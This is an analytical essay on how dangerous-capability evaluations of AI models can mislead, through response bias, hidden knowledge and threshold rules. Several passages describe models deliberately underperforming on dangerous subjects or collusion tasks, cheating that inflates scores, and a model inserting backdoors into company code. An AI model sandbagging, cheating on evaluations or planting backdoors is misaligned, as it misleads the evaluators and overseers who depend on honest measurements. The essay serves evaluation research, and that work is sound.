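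Fine-tuning a model on general text can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. In a further experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a general collection of Wikipedia text. Some of these models had gone through "circuit breaking", training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen topic. Their safeguard quickly stopped working and their biology scores recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General text is unlikely to teach a model specialist virology, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

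Evaluators could therefore try a new method on both filtered and password-locked models before relying on it. A filtered model is known to lack most of a certain body of knowledge, so a method that greatly raises its score without teaching it anything is probably not unlocking knowledge.

### How much a habit can earn

Some evaluation formats are much more vulnerable to response bias than others. For each format, the table gives the highest score a model might get from a fixed answering habit and a control that would reveal the habit.

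| Format | What a fixed habit can earn | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions | 25% for a constant letter if the key is balanced; 46% on WMDP-Bio for the longest option | Delete the question |
| Questions with several right options | Almost nothing if only a perfect answer counts; a lot with partial credit | Count the wrong options chosen |
| Judging whether code has a flaw | An F1 of 0.67 for flagging everything on a balanced set | Add a repaired version of each function |
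| Graded long answers | Whatever the grader awards for general points, length or confidence | Grade an answer written for another task |
| Working exploits and other agent tasks | Usually nothing | Run the result on a fresh target |
| Trials with people | Nothing directly, though expectations can affect the results | Add a group without the model |

Partial credit can greatly raise the score a model gets without knowing the answer. On a question with five options, two of them correct, choosing options at random gives a perfect answer once in 32 attempts on average. If the test instead gives credit for each option the model classifies correctly, a model that selects nothing scores 60%, because it has correctly left out the three wrong options.

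The Virology Capabilities Test includes images, so it is well suited to the blank-image control. Experts averaged 22% on it and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, a difference too large for a small bias to explain. A small bias could, however, explain the differences between recent models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard such differences as meaningful, and a gain of 3 or 4 points from a new prompt would deserve the same caution.

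Long answers are harder to guess than short ones, but a model can pad them with extra suggestions. A grader with a list of required points may credit each one it finds without deducting for errors. If the list has 15 points, an answer with 30 suggestions that covers 12 of them scores 80%, even if the other 18 suggestions are wrong. In signal detection terms, the model has lowered its cut-off for including a suggestion, and the grader has counted the hits and ignored the false alarms.

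Small effects of this kind can matter when a score is near a cut-off. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. An evaluator could measure how much of these scores is generic by grading each task's answers against the other task's grading list. If the mismatched answers earned 0.30, that much of the score would not depend on the task.

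Confidence can also mislead graders. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found dose and yield figures that were guesses, and plans in which the model played down real obstacles until someone objected. Users with the right background caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. A grader without that background, human or automatic, could likewise miss the errors and reward the confident tone. One test would be to rewrite an answer to be shorter and more hedged while keeping the same claims. A grader that responds only to the content should give both versions the same score.

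The experts also reported that the model kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it, which is the closest thing to a default answer in an open-ended task. If that design happened to be right for a test's only scenario, the model would earn full marks, and evaluators couldn't distinguish its default from good judgement. Testing several scenarios that call for different designs would let them do so.

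Agent tasks are at the end of the table least vulnerable to response bias because the result either works or doesn't. OpenAI's highest capability level for cybersecurity requires a model to develop working exploits for many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. An agent can still succeed through a fixed habit, such as trying the same list of common passwords on every target. But a habit that lets an agent into real systems is dangerous in itself, so there is less reason to subtract those successes from the score.

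### Trials with people

Some evaluators test whether a model makes people more capable, which they call uplift. In these tests, the equivalent of removing the input is a control group that does the same task without the model. Evaluators need this comparison to tell how much of the result came from the model and how much the participants could have done anyway.

Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group tested Mythos 5.1 in an exercise where five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Every team used the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results from the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, thought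 they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it.

These are informed opinions, but people who have just spent two days with a tool may misjudge how they would have managed without it, and nobody tested that. A graded plan from a team with ordinary web search would be better evidence, especially if the graders didn't know which teams had used the model.

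Anthropic's exercise compared two specialist teams with three teams of general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Anthropic agrees with its partner that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to establish that. Even a ranking with both specialist teams on top would occur by chance one time in ten.

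Expert ratings also depend on a criterion, which is the rater's standard for what counts as useful help. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. They may have asked it for different things or applied different standards. Having the same person rate two models largely cancels out a difference in standards. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or lower.

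## What should a capability threshold do with a gain of uncertain origin?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. When nobody knows why a score rose, the outcome often depends on the burden of proof. A developer can set a doubtful gain aside if it only has to add safeguards after showing that the model is dangerous, but not if it has to show that the model isn't dangerous.

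### Who has to prove what

*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast of when AI will reach certain capability levels, explains that OpenAI checks whether its models have reached "High" or "Critical" capability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Testers have to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, using a version that almost never refuses. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

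Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. The company's testers give the model scaffolding so that the results reflect what people are likely to build with it. An alert is a reason to investigate and prepare, but it doesn't prove that the model has reached the critical level.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for factors such as under-elicitation. Their elicitation should be state-of-the-art and match what people misusing the model could realistically manage. Their tests should also be valid, which gives evaluators a reason to run an input-removal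 control.

Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it did not claim to have shown this. The company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has a different form. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Under it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. On this summary, Anthropic doesn't have to prove what caused the gain.

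### The alarm at 60%

A gain of uncertain origin can lead a developer into two errors. The developer may add safeguards for a skill the model doesn't have, because a bias or shortcut pushed its score over the threshold. Or the developer may take a large gain from a bias or shortcut as proof that the elicitation was thorough, and declare the model safe while its real skill is still hidden.

The second error is easy to make because developers have to show that they tried hard to bring out a skill. A reviewer may suspect that the developer fine-tuned the model badly if its score doesn't change, but a 17-point gain makes the fine-tuning seem to have worked.

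Suppose a developer tests a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with 1,000 four-option questions and sets an alarm threshold of 60%. Fine-tuning raises the score from 45% to 62%. An evaluator then tests both versions of the model on the answer options without the questions.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and options | 45% | 62% |
| Options only | 30% | 47% |
| Difference | 15 points | 15 points |

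The part of the score that depends on the questions stayed at 15 points, so the before-and-after formula gives a gain of zero. The tuning may only have taught the model to pick the longest option, a rule that scores 46% on the biology benchmark WMDP-Bio.

The 62% score therefore doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Whoever chose the 60% threshold probably assumed that a model guesses correctly 25% of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Such a model scores 60% if it knows 47% of the answers, since (60 − 25)/75 = 0.47. A model that can get 47% from the options alone would have to score about 72% to show the same knowledge. By the same calculation, the tuned model knows 28% of the answers (15/53), up from 21% (15/70) but still well below the 47% that the threshold was probably meant to detect.

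The result doesn't establish safety either. The tuning might have taught the model some chemistry that raised both scores equally. Even with 1,000 questions, a real gain of 5 or 6 points could look like zero by chance.

A more serious problem is that two very different models could produce the same table. One knows only a fifth or so of the answers, while the other knows 70% but has learned to hold back on dangerous subjects. Without that habit, the second model would score 79% even if it guessed only 30% of the remaining answers correctly (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Tuning on correct letters could teach both models the same clues about the options and leave the second model's habit in place. Its developer could then truthfully report that tuning raised the score by 17 points and that, without the shortcut, the score falls back to 45%, far below the alarm.

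The next test should give both versions the same questions without options and have them write out the answers, so the model can't pick the longest option. The developer should also repeat the tuning with written answers instead of letters. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, tuning on written answers took far fewer examples to unlock hidden skills. The alarm needs a new level, because 60% is much harder to reach on written answers than on questions with four options.

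If the written answers don't improve, the developer still has to show that its tuning *could* have revealed a hidden skill. It can test this by trying the same procedure on a password-locked model that hides similar knowledge.

| Written answers after tuning | Same tuning on the locked model | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | Either result | The model has gained usable knowledge, so compare it with the new alarm |
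| No better | Recovers the hidden knowledge | A large hidden skill is less likely |
| No better | Fails | The tuning says little about safety, so try another method |

For the threshold, it often doesn't matter whether tuning unlocked the model's chemistry ability or taught it. If a likely attacker could do the same tuning, the result is dangerous either way. But if the developer used 100,000 examples written by its own weapons experts, the score is much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

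### When elicitation bounds what users could achieve

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on the model's harmful performance in actual use. By this definition, missing a hidden skill is a more serious error than mistaking a bias for skill. A bias that inflates the score makes the bound higher than necessary, but the bound can still be valid. A hidden skill makes the bound too low, as in the example, where the bound would be 62% but the model could score 79%.

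When the danger comes from people who use the model, the testers stand in for them, and the bound holds if the testers have at least as much skill and time. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. New prompting methods can later make a model more dangerous, but a company that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests and respond. If it publishes the parameters, its testers would have to stand in for the whole research community for years, which no team can do.

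A model might also perform better in use than in any test because something in real use brings out a skill. Fine-tuning can rule this out only if whatever makes the model underperform in the test also affects the training examples and training then removes it.

Either condition can fail. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only on collusion, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the training includes no task on which the model holds back. Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model that learns to work like a person might do worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but it can't reward a strategy that the model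 never tries.

The 60% example shows another, more ordinary way training can fail. Training does penalise the model for holding back, because holding back produces wrong letters. But the model can also reduce its errors by learning clues in the options, and if that is easier, its score rises while it continues to hold back. Redwood expects models to usually need few examples to stop underperforming, much as they need few to stop refusing. If so, this failure should be rare when the training answers are long and contain few clues, and more likely when they are single letters.

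Tests on locked models are also limited here, because they only show whether a method can recover performance that researchers have already seen. Researchers can't build a locked model that hides a model's best performance if they have never seen it.

Evaluators can also look for evidence outside the score. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how the group tested GPT-5 before its release. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating, which would have inflated the scores. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had built the model, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

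### What to do while the cause is unknown

Some would treat any crossing as real because missing a danger costs more than a false alarm. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, a developer that wants the lowest expected cost should act when the probability of danger is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose the 62% score put the probability of danger at 60% and the options-only test lowered it to 20%. The developer should still act, because 20% is about ten times the cut-off. When the harm could be catastrophic, a failed control rarely lowers the probability enough to change the decision.

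One reason to discount such gains is that, across many models, counting them can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 2 of 40 models have a dangerous skill, and a test flags both but also flags 12 of the others. Six in every seven alarms are then false. Each one may delay a release or block biologists with legitimate questions, and staff will learn to look for reasons to dismiss the next one. The company may also be tempted to raise the threshold. According to the trade publication Forkast, an expert panel that rated AI companies found that industry leaders had weakened or dropped promises to pause near dangerous levels, which its members called "moving goalposts". The panel did not blame false alarms for this, but a company can more easily defend raising a threshold if it is triggered whenever a model prefers long answers.

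Discounting is one-sided if a developer runs controls only after an unwelcome alarm, because the controls can then remove alarms but never add any. The developer should therefore choose the controls and the size of any discount in advance, and apply them to models below the alarm as well. A model may score below the alarm because it habitually refuses or answers "no".

A third group would base thresholds on performance on real tasks and on how much a model helps people, since a fixed answering habit rarely produces a working exploit. This avoids most of the problems with multiple-choice tests. But evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they have to use safer substitutes. Trials with people can also fail to bring out a model's full ability, because participants who use it badly get little help from it.

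Even with good data, somebody has to decide which kind of help counts towards a threshold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both can be true, because faster work doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount. Cotra assumes that better methods account for only part of a model's progress, so doubling overall progress would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, methods improve only with the square root of the speedup in labour, so labour would have to speed up four to nine times. She puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because new ideas get harder to find. A threshold of "five times faster" would be met by the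 staff's estimate but not by METR's.

For the 60% alarm, the developer can follow the cost argument and apply the safeguards provisionally, then run the written test by a fixed date. It should lift the safeguards only if the written answers stay poor *and* the same tuning works on the locked model. This limits the burden of a false alarm without treating an empty gain as reassurance.

### When the default is the danger

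So far, an amplified default has counted as an empty gain, but a harmful default can matter in itself. Evaluators distinguish a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in some way, from a skill. Redwood admits it has no precise way to separate propensities from skills. Its definition of a capability evaluation covers any measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model adds to a company's code each month.

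The number of backdoors a model adds to code depends on how often it tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose a model makes 100,000 changes to code in a month, tries to add a backdoor in one of every 10,000, and succeeds in 30% of its attempts. It adds three backdoors. If a new prompt makes it try in one of every 1,000 changes, it adds 30, although its skill hasn't improved.

This is a good reason to measure defaults, and the EU code calls for developers to assess propensities as well as capabilities. But that reason doesn't justify counting every shift in a default towards a capability threshold. A preference for the longest option in a chemistry test is harmless, and results from a steering vector used only in the laboratory are weak evidence of what the released model tends to do. The defaults that matter are those the model shows in use or that a user could easily bring out.

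Arguments for safety can involve both skill and propensity, because a model that can't do serious harm is safer even if it is inclined to try. Anthropic said in October 2025 that its policy would require more work on risks from a model's own behaviour once a model passed a certain capability threshold.

The same reasoning appears in a review for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Such an argument depends on how well those capabilities were elicited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which they were reviewing, acknowledges as a limitation that models "might have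 stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

### How METR and Anthropic judged a doubling

METR's reviews of the risk from automated research show how evaluators handle a gain whose cause is in doubt. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. One fault was in a staff survey, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and therefore as evidence of safety.

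Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but still short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

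In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again assessed the danger separately from the threshold. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

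On the same day, METR published its own estimate, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In the main analysis, scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

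With a threshold at 2, these figures can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. A company that must prove a crossing before acting would do nothing, while one that must act unless it can rule out a crossing would act.

A preference for "yes" is unlikely to have caused a trend across so many benchmarks. But Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger, just as a low starting score exaggerates the effect of training. The threshold compares progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. If a company now gains 19 points a year, its progress is 1.9 times as fast as an earlier average of 10 points a year, but only 1.6 times as fast as a best sustained rate of 12.

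The choice of models also mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could support a different interpretation, in which capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. That interpretation is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR also had to judge what caused the increase. It ruled out faster growth in computing power for training and attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Outsiders can't check that judgement properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's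 reason was that the details could help other developers speed up.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, the company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

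Because the policy covers expected progress, Anthropic could act without first settling whether 1.9 was close enough to 2. Under the same kind of rule, a developer in the chemistry case that expected its next model to pass the written test could strengthen its safeguards now, however it interpreted the 62%. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a score. A company could also underestimate its progress, and no control on the current model would reveal the mistake.
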